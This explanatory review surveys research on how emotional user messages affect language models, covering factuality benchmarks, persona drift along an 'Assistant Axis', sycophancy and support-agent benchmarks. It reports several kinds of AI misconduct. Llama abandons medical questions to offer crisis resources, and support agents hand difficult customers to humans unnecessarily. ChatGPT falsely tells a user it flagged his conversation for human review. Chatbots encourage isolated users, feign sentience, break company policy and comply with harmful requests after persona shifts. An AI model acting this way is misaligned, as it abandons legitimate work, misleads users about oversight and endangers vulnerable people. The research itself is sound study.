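Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, built a benchmark called EMOFACT that includes tasks with open-ended answers. They took 1,664 questions from ten existing datasets and wrote sad, angry, happy and desperate sentences to add to them. Each question appeared with each mood twice, once with the added sentence before it and once after, which gave 13,312 versions. The question and its instructions never changed. In one example, a problem about average typing speed ends with "I feel lost in a dark void, drowning in despair".

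The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model, along with two fine-tuned versions of each. The table shows some of the original Llama's scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Test | No emotion | Emotion before the question | Emotion after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reasoning, open-ended | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Medical knowledge, multiple choice | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Honesty under pressure | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
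| Grade-school mathematics | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Trivia | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Writing code | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Llama's score fell only slightly on code, the test closest to the developer's problem. Its score in mathematics improved, for no obvious reason. The large drop was in open-ended medical reasoning, where its score fell from 0.43 to 0.29, averaged over both positions. Shi and colleagues report that Llama sometimes directed the user to crisis-support resources instead of answering the medical question.

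Llama did slightly better on the multiple-choice test when the user sounded emotional, so a loss of medical knowledge is unlikely to explain its result on the open-ended test. The comparison is not exact because the two tests use different questions, but only the open-ended test let the model write a different kind of reply.

If redirection caused the whole drop, and affected easy and hard questions equally, the model abandoned about a third of all the emotional medical questions (1 − 0.29/0.43) and about 60% of those that ended with the emotional sentence. The true figures are lower if some of the drop came from worse medical reasoning.

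This is the clearest case in these experiments of a model mistaking one kind of message for another. The model was given a medical problem with a reference answer, and it replied as if the user were in danger. This mistake may be especially likely in medicine because people in crisis also talk about illness, symptoms and drugs, so medical content is weaker evidence against a crisis than code is.

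A real person who wrote about a dark void while asking a medical question might need a helpline number, but the assistant could give one and still answer the question.

Llama's medical score also depended on the mood of the sentence. It fell to 0.25 with desperate sentences, 0.26 with angry ones and 0.29 with sad ones, but only to 0.39 with happy ones. DeepSeek's score fell less, from 0.51 to 0.45 on average. The fine-tuned versions of Llama lost only about 0.04 each. Both original models are small, with about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Shi and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently.

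### Why position mattered, and why honesty rose

Almost all of Llama's losses on medical questions came when the emotional sentence followed the question. The end of a message may more strongly influence what kind of reply seems likely to follow, so a medical problem that ends in despair looks more like a message about despair. In the typing-speed example, the emotional sentence even comes after the instructions for formatting the answer.

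This isn't a general rule, though. Zhao and colleagues found that the position of the emotion made little difference in mathematics. But in EMOFACT, DeepSeek's mathematics score fell from 0.83 to 0.73 when the emotion came first and only to 0.82 when it came last.

The MASK honesty test pressures a model to say something it doesn't believe. For example, one prompt demands a persuasive article proving that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax. A second model then judges whether the reply contradicts the first model's belief, which the researchers have asked about separately. Emotional sentences raised honesty scores in all six versions of the models, by 0.05 to 0.24, though the rise also depended on position. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotion can trigger a more careful mode, in which the model puts honest help ahead of agreement.

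Another possible explanation is that the model sometimes didn't write the article. The judge classifies evasive replies and refusals separately from replies that support either side. A reply that consoles the user and never mentions the moon doesn't contradict the model's beliefs, so it could raise the honesty score without the model becoming more truthful.

Llama's results fit this explanation fairly well. When the emotional text came after the question, honesty rose by 0.24 and medical accuracy fell by 0.26, but both changed by only 0.01 when it came first. Desperate sentences produced the largest change in both tests. Angry sentences don't fit the explanation, because they reduced medical accuracy by 0.17 and left honesty unchanged.

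In a separate test, Shi and colleagues measured how often a model did not choose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion. Llama's rate rose from 6% to about 8% when the message was emotional, so it still agreed with the user more than nine times in ten. If emotion does make this model more careful, that care does little to stop it from flattering people.

### Does a negative message get a negative reply?

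Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, put 52 questions to GPT-4, each with neutral, positive and negative wording. Only 11.5% of the answers to negative wording were negative, while 53.8% were neutral and 34.6% positive. Bardol calls this *emotional rebound* and describes the model as shifting into a "comfort mode". By comparison, 15.4% of the answers to neutral wording were positive.

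The finding is narrower than its name suggests. The negative version of one question was "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration", followed by a request for agreement, which expresses scepticism rather than distress. GPT-4 also rated its own answers, with instructions to count an answer as positive if it took an affirmative position on the question. Even a curt reply that coffee does help would therefore count as positive. So some of the rebound may be the model disagreeing with a doubtful user, which is often what an accurate assistant should do.

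Bardol also reports that the effect disappears on sensitive topics such as justice and drugs. The accompanying percentages don't support this, since 67% of the answers to negatively worded sensitive questions were negative, compared with 8% when the wording was neutral.

Some evidence also counts against a general tendency to comfort people. When Patel and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for feedback on arguments, mathematics solutions and poems, it gave less positive feedback if the request sounded insecure. This result is also weak, because the same model wrote most of the emotional sentences and judged the feedback.

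*How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) tested emotion in conversations with people rather than by adding a sentence to a fixed question. Participants worked with GPT-4o on a public statement for a toy company whose product had caused health complaints. After the first draft, they asked for improvements twice while praising the model, blaming it, expressing anger or staying neutral. Raters who didn't know the condition scored the improvement from 1 to 5. The average was 3.70 after praise, 3.53 after anger and 2.84 after neutral requests. The average after blame was 3.32, which did not differ significantly from neutral.

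In this experiment, the model kept to its task when the messages were angry, and the drafts improved more. The participants wrote their own follow-up messages, though, so the requests could differ in content as well as tone. Bernays and colleagues controlled for message length, but an angry message may still be more specific about what is wrong with a draft than a calm one of the same length.

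## Do models slip into another character when a conversation turns emotional?

Detecting whether a coding assistant has begun to write as an intimate friend requires conversations longer than one exam answer and a way to measure how far a reply is from the assistant's usual character. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues built such a measure from the activations of three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In their simulated conversations, all three models moved away from their usual character when users talked through emotional troubles, but stayed near it when users wanted help with code. It is less clear whether the models had taken on another character or had only changed how they spoke.

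### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues began with 275 roles, including editor, consultant, jester and ghost. Each role had five system prompts telling the model to play it. Under every prompt, they asked the same 240 questions, chosen because different characters would answer them differently. One was "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" This gave 1,200 responses per role. They also collected 1,200 responses from each model as its ordinary self, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

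Another model judged whether each response played its role fully, partly or not at all. The team discarded the responses that didn't play the role and separated the full from the partial ones. For each remaining group, they averaged the activations in a middle layer over every token in the responses. Each average is a *role vector*, a long list of numbers for that role. Since every role answered the same questions, the differences between vectors come mostly from the roles.

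The team then ran *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, fantastical characters such as the bard and the ghost were towards one end of the first direction, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were towards the other. Each model's ordinary character was almost at the consultants' end of this direction and somewhere in the middle of the other main ones.

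The *Assistant Axis* is a simpler version of this first direction. Lu and colleagues took the average activations of the ordinary assistant and subtracted the average of all the fully played roles:

axis = average(default assistant) − average(role vectors)

To score a reply on the axis, the researchers multiplied each of its average activations by the corresponding number in the axis and added up the products. Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, and averaged (8, 3) for the assistant and (2, 5) for the roles. The axis would be the difference, (6, −2), and the assistant's average would score 42 and the roles' average 2. A reply at (7, 3) would score 42 − 6 = 36, close to the assistant, while a reply at (3, 5) would score 18 − 10 = 8, close to the roles.

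Shifting a model's activations along the axis also changes its behavior. When the team told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. After they shifted its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. After a larger shift, it called itself C-17 and talked about praying to "the god of the code". Large shifts often produced this mystical, theatrical style.

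### Which conversations move a model away

Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations in four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each domain they wrote five user profiles with 20 topics each, for a total of 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, played the user in separate runs, so that the results would not depend on one model's quirks. People read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

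In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they drifted much further, whichever model played the user. To find out which kinds of message were responsible, the team grouped user messages by meaning and compared the groups that drew replies nearest to the assistant end with those that drew replies furthest from it.

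| Replies stayed near the assistant | Replies moved away |
|---|---|
| A bounded task, such as writing a checklist | An emotional disclosure, such as hands shaking in a pottery class |
| A technical question | Pressure on the model to reflect on its own nature |
| Editing and refinement | A demand to describe what its experience is like |
| A practical how-to question | A request for writing in a particular voice |

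The developer's message about the invoice test fits both categories, since it contains a bounded task and an emotional disclosure. Lu and colleagues analysed whole messages, so their results don't show which part would affect the model more.

The right-hand column also includes a simulated user's request to make a piece of writing "rougher, more ironic", which a good assistant should carry out. A model that complies will sound less like a consultant, so its score will fall. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the model has dropped the task or that anything has gone wrong.

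Distance from the assistant does carry some risk. In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied (with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across models). Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones. But the model complied more as a demon than as an angel, though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant end.

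### A slow slide or a fresh inference?

One of the paper's own analyses points to a process other than gradual drift. The public summary from Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes therapy-style conversations as making the model "steadily drift away", which suggests that each emotional message pushes it a little further.

For each model, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning. They then fitted a formula that used only the latest message to predict the model's position on the axis in its next reply. R², the share of the variation that the formula accounts for, was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the position, but only 0.10 for the change in position since the previous reply.

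The user's latest message predicts the model's resulting position better than it predicts how far the model moved. If each message pushed the model from its previous position, the message should predict the movement better. The result therefore suggests that the model infers what kind of conversation it is in anew at every turn, mostly from the latest message. This fits the account of language models as inferring a kind of text from its context, though here the latest message would count for much more than the rest.

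Fresh inference can also produce the figure of 0.10, so the figure is not good evidence that messages barely matter. Suppose the latest message accounts for 65% of the variation in position and the earlier conversation has no effect. The change since the last reply then depends on the latest message and the one before it, but the formula uses only the latest. If successive messages were unrelated, the latest would account for about a third of the variation in the change. If their effects on position had a correlation of 0.55, because a person who was sad a minute ago is usually still sad, the share would fall to about a tenth.

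The regression doesn't rule out a slide, however. The messages came from all four domains, so the regression may predict well partly because messages about code differ from messages in therapy conversations. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that a user's message depends on the conversation before it. The previous eleven replies may have led somebody to write on the twelfth turn that they will never talk to anyone else, and the embedding of that message would then reflect the effect of those replies.

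A conversation can grow steadily warmer even if the model's earlier replies affect its later ones only through the user's messages. Suppose each reply is 10% warmer than the message it answers, and the user's next message matches that reply. The 15th reply would be about four times as warm as the user's first message.

Loops of this kind may explain some of the odder *attractor states*, conditions that conversations tend to reach from different starting points. Ko and Geiping describe one that Anthropic reported in 2025, when it let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other. More than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and very few words. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies. In Ko and Geiping's own experiments, each model paired with a copy of itself still settled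 into its own style when nobody assigned it a side to argue. A distressed person differs from a copy of the same model, but can also match and strengthen what they read.

Ordinary questions can also bring a model back to the assistant character. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, the user first told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its score dropped. Later the user asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After Qwen had answered several of these, its score was back in the assistant's range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, although it had complied with the earlier ones every time. The return took several questions, which suggests that the earlier conversation still had some influence. Similarly, a coding assistant that has started to sound like a confidant could return to its usual character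 when the developer pastes in another failing test.

### Coding doesn't guarantee the usual character

Real coding sessions are much longer than 15 turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions from people using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, most of them for software work. They copied the conversation at various points, asked the copy a question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and then discarded the copy so the question wouldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

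After filler, a model typically said it had no preferences, but after a real session it might choose Python and praise its quick feedback. The team scored how assistant-like the answers were from 0 to 3, and 17 of the 23 models tested on one long session lost at least 0.30 points. The shift often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily afterwards. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had a similar effect, so the shift didn't depend on a shared history with one user.

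These results are compatible with those from the calm coding conversations in the Assistant Axis study. Ding and colleagues asked the model to set its work aside and answer a personal question, while Lu and colleagues measured it as it worked. Naming a favourite language is also a much smaller change than declaring love. But the sessions show that how a model talks about itself can change even when the user isn't upset. This didn't necessarily make the work worse. When the models continued the same task, the real session made their use of software tools more accurate, which Ding and colleagues attribute to useful context in the session.

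### Two isolated users

Two of the case studies by Lu and colleagues show why a change of character matters when the user is vulnerable. A person or another model played the user in both.

In the first conversation, the user told Qwen they were afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen presented itself as someone who would always listen. As the user withdrew from other people, Qwen supported their plan to live off-grid. When they said they would never talk to anyone else, it promised, "I will be with you forever". It also missed a possible allusion to suicide.

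In the second conversation, the user grew attached to Llama. Its early replies were cautious and described its purpose as assistance, but a later one claimed, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea instead of treating it as an emergency.

In both conversations, the model's position on the Assistant Axis fell as its replies got worse. When the researchers replayed the same user messages while keeping the activations within a normal range, both models still offered support but encouraged contact with other people. The replay is better evidence than the fall alone because it shows that changing the activations along the axis changes the replies. It doesn't show that the user's sadness, rather than what they said about isolation and attachment, caused the fall.

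### What moved along the axis?

The experiment changed the topic and the tone of the conversation together. Simulated users in the therapy-like domain were upset, and they also talked about their lives, which coding users have little reason to do. None of the four domains was designed around an upset user with a technical task. The model also drifted in philosophical conversations, where the topic is far from ordinary assistant work but the user need not be distressed. A better experiment would test calm and distressed wording on both personal and technical topics. If the model drifted when a user calmly described a bereavement but not when a user despaired over a bug, the topic would be the better explanation.

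The axis may also measure genre as much as character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features, to look for what separates the assistant from role-play. Strengthening or weakening features associated with narrative moved the model between the two. The paper suggests that a model may distinguish the assistant from a role-played character using some of the same mechanisms that distinguish an assistant's reply from a story. A model with a low score might therefore have shifted to more literary or intimate writing without taking on a particular new character.

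When Lu and colleagues shifted base models towards the assistant end, the models more often described their job as a helping profession, such as therapy or consulting. If a therapist's manner is close to the assistant's, a model that responded to distress by becoming a professional counsellor should not move very far. The large shifts in therapy-like conversations look more like a move towards intimacy or drama, as in the Qwen and Llama cases. However, the score is calculated from activations over the reply's own tokens, so warm and personal wording could lower it whatever character the model is playing.

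Later papers found two problems with using the axis as a measure. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) points out that the same reply can get different scores depending on which version of a model reads it, so a claim that a fine-tuned model stays near the axis has to specify which version read the replies. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tested nine languages and found that an axis built in the language of the conversation pushed the model away from the assistant slightly more strongly than an English one did. Neither problem explains the difference between therapy and coding in the original experiment, where each model read its own replies, but both make it risky to compare scores between models.

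The models in the drift experiment had no system prompt assigning them a role, which matters more to anyone deploying an assistant. They were general assistants, and a general assistant that discusses a user's grief is still doing its job. An instruction to repair code might have kept them from drifting, but its effect might also have faded. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models lost a character set by the system prompt within a few turns.

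*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tracked assigned characters over 100 turns in three model families, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek. Models told to be cold grew warmer and more humanlike, and models told to be sarcastic became less hostile. In both cases the assigned character weakened as the model moved back towards its default, which is fairly warm. A coding assistant told to be brief could get chattier and more sympathetic over an afternoon in the same way, without coming near the far end of the Assistant Axis.

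The simulated users are another weakness. Lu and colleagues say that a study with people would help validate the drift. Real users may change the subject, notice that a reply sounds odd, or leave. They may also keep talking to a model for months, which a 15-turn simulation can't capture.

### Chatbots as therapy clients

Another way to study changes of character is to give the model the role of a therapy client. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) told chatbots that they were clients and asked them standard questions about their early years, relationships and fears. The researcher acted as the therapist and offered reassurance such as "You can fully trust me as your therapist".

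ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini produced life stories that presented their training as a painful childhood. Gemini compared its pretraining to waking up among a billion televisions playing at once, and described its trainers as strict parents. Grok wrote of hitting invisible walls. The prompts had not mentioned trauma, punishment or shame. Anthropic's Claude declined the role, said it had no feelings, and expressed concern for the user instead.

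The team then varied the set-up over 525 sessions. In one experiment with four conditions, the interviewer was warm, stayed neutral, used cognitive therapy techniques to restate each answer in a new light, or declined to engage with feelings. Every session ended with the GAD-7, a questionnaire that scores human anxiety from 0 to 21, where 10 or more counts as moderate or severe. The researchers also counted how often each answer mentioned emotional themes, such as shame, and technical ones, such as training and constraints.

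| Interviewer's stance | Average anxiety score | Emotional themes per answer | Technical themes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 13.1 | 1.78 | 1.99 |
| Cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 2.39 | 2.07 |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0.40 | 2.54 |
| Declines to discuss feelings | 0.00 | 0.27 | 2.74 |

The models kept talking about their training and limits whatever the interviewer did, but they described them as wounds when the therapist was warm and as engineering when the therapist was neutral. Recognising the test doesn't explain this difference, because the models recognised the questionnaire in all 100 sessions of this experiment.

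Khadangi and colleagues also ran a test close to the one needed to follow up the Assistant Axis regression. They asked some models all the questions in one continuous chat and gave others a fresh chat for each question. The first answers contained an average of 2.33 of the recurring themes in both conditions. After that, the number rose slightly in the continuous chats and fell slightly in the fresh ones, but the difference over whole sessions was small and not statistically significant. The role and the question were enough to produce the story, and the accumulated conversation strengthened it somewhat.

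Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", because similar themes appeared when they replaced the therapy session with a performance review. A simpler explanation is that a language model that has to discuss its strengths and limitations has little to talk about except its training, evaluation and constraints. When the team told the models to call themselves "the model" and avoid emotional language, shame disappeared from all 175 answers but the total number of themes hardly changed, which fits this explanation.

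The study is only indirect evidence about the upset developer. The researchers assigned the client role outright, so the models were following an instruction rather than slipping into another character. The emotional pressure came from a therapist's warmth, not a user's pain, and warmth didn't always increase disclosure. In a separate experiment, Gemini produced fewer of the themes with a warm interviewer. The study does show how much the relationship implied by a conversation can change a model's account of itself, and that a model can still do other tasks while this happens. The team interrupted the sessions with recipe requests and factual questions, and the models fully complied with 687 of 800 (85.9%), though in some sessions the client's themes also appeared in the answers.

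### A new character or a very agreeable one?

Sycophancy is a rival explanation for many of the worrying replies. A model that tends to agree with people will tell a lonely user that withdrawing is wise and a user in love that it loves them back. It can do this without changing character, because the ordinary assistant is already inclined to please. In one case reported by Lu and colleagues, a user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The researchers describe such replies as sycophantic reinforcement, although Qwen had also moved far from the assistant end.

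*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for behavior that encourages attachment to a chatbot, explains that a model can be sycophantic without encouraging attachment, for example by accepting a false mathematical claim. It can also encourage attachment without being sycophantic, by trying to form a closer bond than the user asked for. This second kind of reply is better evidence of a change of character, because agreeing with the user can't account for it. Alex Carter's decade of experience is an example, though it appeared only after a direct change to Qwen's activations. Qwen's promise to stay forever is harder to classify, because the user had just said they would talk to nobody else.

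The effect of agreeing with a user also depends on what the user believes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared conversations with deluded users and matched conversations with users who were only distressed. When a model had accepted the user's premises for at least four turns in a row, its score for intervening to keep the user safe was 0.24 in the delusional conversations and 0.60 in the distressed ones. People who say they are about to be fired are often right, and a model can accept that and still respond well, but accepting that a user has awakened a machine leaves much less room for a safe reply.

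The two explanations may partly describe the same thing, because sycophancy can be a trait of a character. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that sycophantic and non-sycophantic characters separated clearly along a direction in a model's activations. If an emotional conversation moved a model towards the sycophantic characters, the model would change character and become more agreeable at the same time.

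Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

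Sycophancy was too common to explain by itself why the claims of sentience clustered after romantic messages. Something about those messages made a feeling, conscious character more likely, as the inference account predicts. But an agreeable model would also tell a user in love that it can love, so the clustering doesn't show which explanation is right. The logs also don't show how often such conversations happen, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who had already come to harm, and 81% of the chats were with one model, GPT-4o.

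Models also differ. In a test by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, described in 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model held back. Grok called itself "the unwritten consonant between breaths", a mystical style much like the one Lu and colleagues produced by pushing models far from the assistant end.

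The longest well-documented case involves Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner. In May 2025, over about 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the full transcripts, more than a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that ChatGPT also told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and encouraged him to build a tractor beam.

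When Brooks realised what had happened, he wrote that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". He asked whether that was true, and it said it had triggered a flag manually. Some hours later he asked for the "status of self report", and it told him the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident. These claims were false, because ChatGPT could not request a review or see whether one was under way, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler.

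Those replies sound like a competent support agent handling a complaint, not a lover, a mystic or a friend. A support agent is close to the assistant's normal character. Brooks's question was also phrased like a workplace request for a status, and people normally answer such requests by giving one. Measuring how far the model had moved from the assistant character might have shown nothing unusual, though nobody can check without ChatGPT's activations.

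The evidence on sycophancy is more direct. The journalist Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly…* that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had blamed the model's excessive agreement for making the case worse. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI already had classifiers (programs that label messages automatically) that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but that nobody had connected them to the rest of the company's safety process. OpenAI said the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the product's responses to people in distress.

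## What happens to assistants with a set job when users are upset?

Lu and colleagues measured drift in general assistants with no set job. A company's support assistant has a job and rules to follow, and it can take actions such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. Researchers can therefore check its work in the company's records after the conversation.

Developers call such an assistant an *agent*, meaning a model that can act through software tools as well as write. Many tests of agents copy the design of τ-bench, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. The agent's system prompt contains a company's policy. A second language model plays the user, with private instructions about what to ask for. At each step the agent either replies or calls a tool, for example to look up or cancel an order. When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the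 correct final state, and the agent passes only if they match.

The airline policy in these tests shows how a customer's feelings can matter. If the airline cancels a flight, the agent may offer a certificate worth $100 per passenger. The customer must complain and explicitly ask for compensation, and must also have silver or gold status, travel insurance or a business-class ticket. Giving a certificate to a regular member with an uninsured economy ticket breaks the policy, even if the customer is distressed. But an agent that writes like an intimate friend can pass if it makes the right changes, because the database check measures whether the agent completed the task, not its tone or character.

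### A benchmark with emotional customers

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) assigns emotions to its simulated users. It has 580 tasks in ten domains, including airlines, telecoms, telehealth and banking. Its 22 emotions are types of anger, fear, disgust, sadness and enjoyment. Each can combine with three levels each of politeness, urgency and trust, which gives 594 conditions. For each task, a model described how somebody making that request would probably feel, and software matched the description to one of the conditions. An anxious telecoms customer, for example, tells the agent, "I don't have time to repeat myself."

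Many of the emotional users may not be upset. In one sample task, a delighted telehealth patient tells the agent, "You're absolutely crushing it!" The team also generated training conversations by the same method, and in more than half of the successful ones it kept, the user's emotion was excitement or peace. If the test tasks have a similar mix, the scores measure how agents handle cheerful customers as much as how they handle angry ones.

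The simulated user can also end the conversation if the agent keeps asking unnecessary questions or makes too little progress. This counts as a failure even if the agent could have finished the task. Simulated users ended 526 of 7,048 training conversations (7.5%) this way. Frustrated and exasperated users accounted for 20.5% of these, compared with 12.3% of the other failures.

Singh and colleagues ran each test task three times and reported two main scores. One is the average success rate over all attempts. The other, *pass^3*, is the share of tasks that the agent completes in all three attempts, which shows whether a company can rely on it. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *ECom-Bench*, give the general formula for a task with c successes in n attempts:

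pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. A task that succeeds in two of three attempts adds 2/3 to pass^1, 1/3 to pass^2 and nothing to pass^3.

| Model playing the user | Best agent | Average success | Success in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 55.9% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | 78.6% | 66.5% |

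If DeepSeek had an independent 55.9% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would complete about 17% of tasks three times in a row (0.559³). It actually completed 32.2%, so it is fairly dependable on some tasks and usually fails others.

The scores also depend heavily on which model plays the user. On the same tasks, GLM-5.3 averaged 51.9% with the Qwen user and 78.6% with the GLM user. This gap of almost 27 points is larger than any effect of anger in the controlled experiments described below.

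Singh and colleagues conclude that agents perform substantially worse with emotional users, but their results don't show this. Every task has a version without the emotion, intended for controlled comparisons, but they report no scores for it. The tasks are difficult anyway, with correct solutions averaging 6.5 tool calls, compared with 3.0 in τ-bench. An agent that fails at them might do almost as badly with a calm customer.

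Most of the errors also look ordinary. The team had another model review 6,961 failed conversations from eight agents. Missing or extra actions made up 25% to 36% of the faults, depending on the domain, while neglect of the user's emotional needs made up less than 1.7% in every domain. The most common single fault was misunderstanding the request or a tool's output, at 15.9%. These categories don't show how often an agent stopped working to comfort the user, because the review would have counted that as a missed action or an early stop.

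Agents often broke company policy as well. Even among the stronger models, the violation rate reached about 67% for some emotions in telehealth and 91% in telecoms. In telecoms, a common fault was giving out information before completing the required checks. Without the calm versions, we can't tell whether an anxious customer made the agent skip those checks or whether it skips them for everyone.

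### Changing only the customer

A better test gives the same task to customers with different personalities. *AgentWorld* (2026) assigns simulated users scores on five personality traits, so a patient person and an impatient one can request the same $50 transfer. τ-Trait, a benchmark He and colleagues built in 2025, also varies traits such as impatience and confusion.

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, measured how much agents' success falls when users are difficult instead of cooperative. They ran 157 τ-bench tasks and 89 booking tasks from the MultiWOZ dataset four times each. Their impatient user may lose their temper when the agent reports a failure or still hasn't finished after receiving all the information it needs, and the chance of this rises with each new delay or failure. The user then insults the agent, threatens it or tells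 it to hurry, and remains cynical for the rest of the conversation.

Another of their users is friendly but keeps talking about unrelated interests, and complains if the agent ignores them. The team reran any conversation in which the user hadn't given all the information the task required, so missing information can't explain the differences. The table shows the percentage of τ-bench tasks each agent completed.

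| Agent | Cooperative user | Impatient user | Off-topic user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.5 | 45.1 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4 | 37.6 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9 | 24.8 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 21.8 | 17.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 12.0 | 8.8 | 6.8 |

On average, impatience lowered success by 2.9 percentage points and off-topic talk by 7.0. The losses on MultiWOZ were about twice as large, at 5.9 and 14.4 points, and varied more between models. Llama lost 15.1 points there with impatient users, while GPT-4.1 nano gained 3.1. All five agents are well behind today's best models, and GPT-4.1 mini, which scored highest, lost very little to impatience.

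Off-topic talk therefore hurt performance more than twice as much as anger did on both benchmarks. This fits the idea that a change of topic distracts a model from its job more than a change of tone does. Lu and colleagues couldn't test this because their conversations changed both. The comparison is imperfect because the impatient user became angry only after something had gone wrong, and because off-topic talk used up some of the 30 steps the agent had for each task.

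Shim and colleagues left out eight τ-bench tasks in which the right solution was to transfer the customer to a human. They had found that agents transferred difficult users far too often, and an agent that always transferred them would have passed all eight. An agent that transfers a customer unnecessarily also abandons its task, and in a real company it would send the angriest customers to the human staff.

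Wang and colleagues varied anger and impatience separately, although the two often occur together. They had GPT-4o handle 20 customer-service tasks for simulated customers who were calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague. The table shows the average percentage of successful attempts.

| Customer | Calm | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and clear | 58.3 | 55.0 |
| Impatient and clear | 48.1 | 46.6 |
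| Patient and vague | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Impatient and vague | 45.0 | 40.0 |

Averaged over the four rows, anger lowered success by about 2.5 points, impatience by 5.9 and vagueness by about 8. Impatient customers left before the agent had the information it needed, and vague ones didn't supply the right keywords. An angry customer who explains the problem clearly and waits for an answer gets nearly the same service as a calm one.

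Each of the 20 tasks is worth five points, so the effect of anger amounts to half a task and could easily be noise. Agents scored slightly higher on pass^3 with angry customers, by 1.25 points on average. Wang and colleagues report that anger can cause the agent to invent an answer instead of using a tool to find one, but this can't have caused many failures here. They chose these 20 tasks because the customer's persona strongly influenced them, so the effect on ordinary tasks is probably smaller.

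### When a customer's tone affects the decision

A customer's tone can also affect a decision that the agent should base on something else. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested support agents on 668 tickets with 14 simulated customer behaviours. Part of the agents' job is to prioritise tickets using the company's rules about how serious each type of problem is. In one behaviour, *urgency mismatch*, the customer sounds alarmed about a minor problem or calm about a serious one.

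Agents resolved 66% of tickets from plain, cooperative customers and a smaller share for each of the other 13 behaviours. They did worst with customers who gave a wrong detail and corrected it in the next message, where their success rate was less than half that for cooperative customers. The next hardest were customers who repeatedly asked for a human, followed by those whose alarm or calm didn't match the problem. Frustration wasn't among the three hardest behaviours. Each ticket was paired with only one behaviour, though, so some of these differences may reflect harder tickets.

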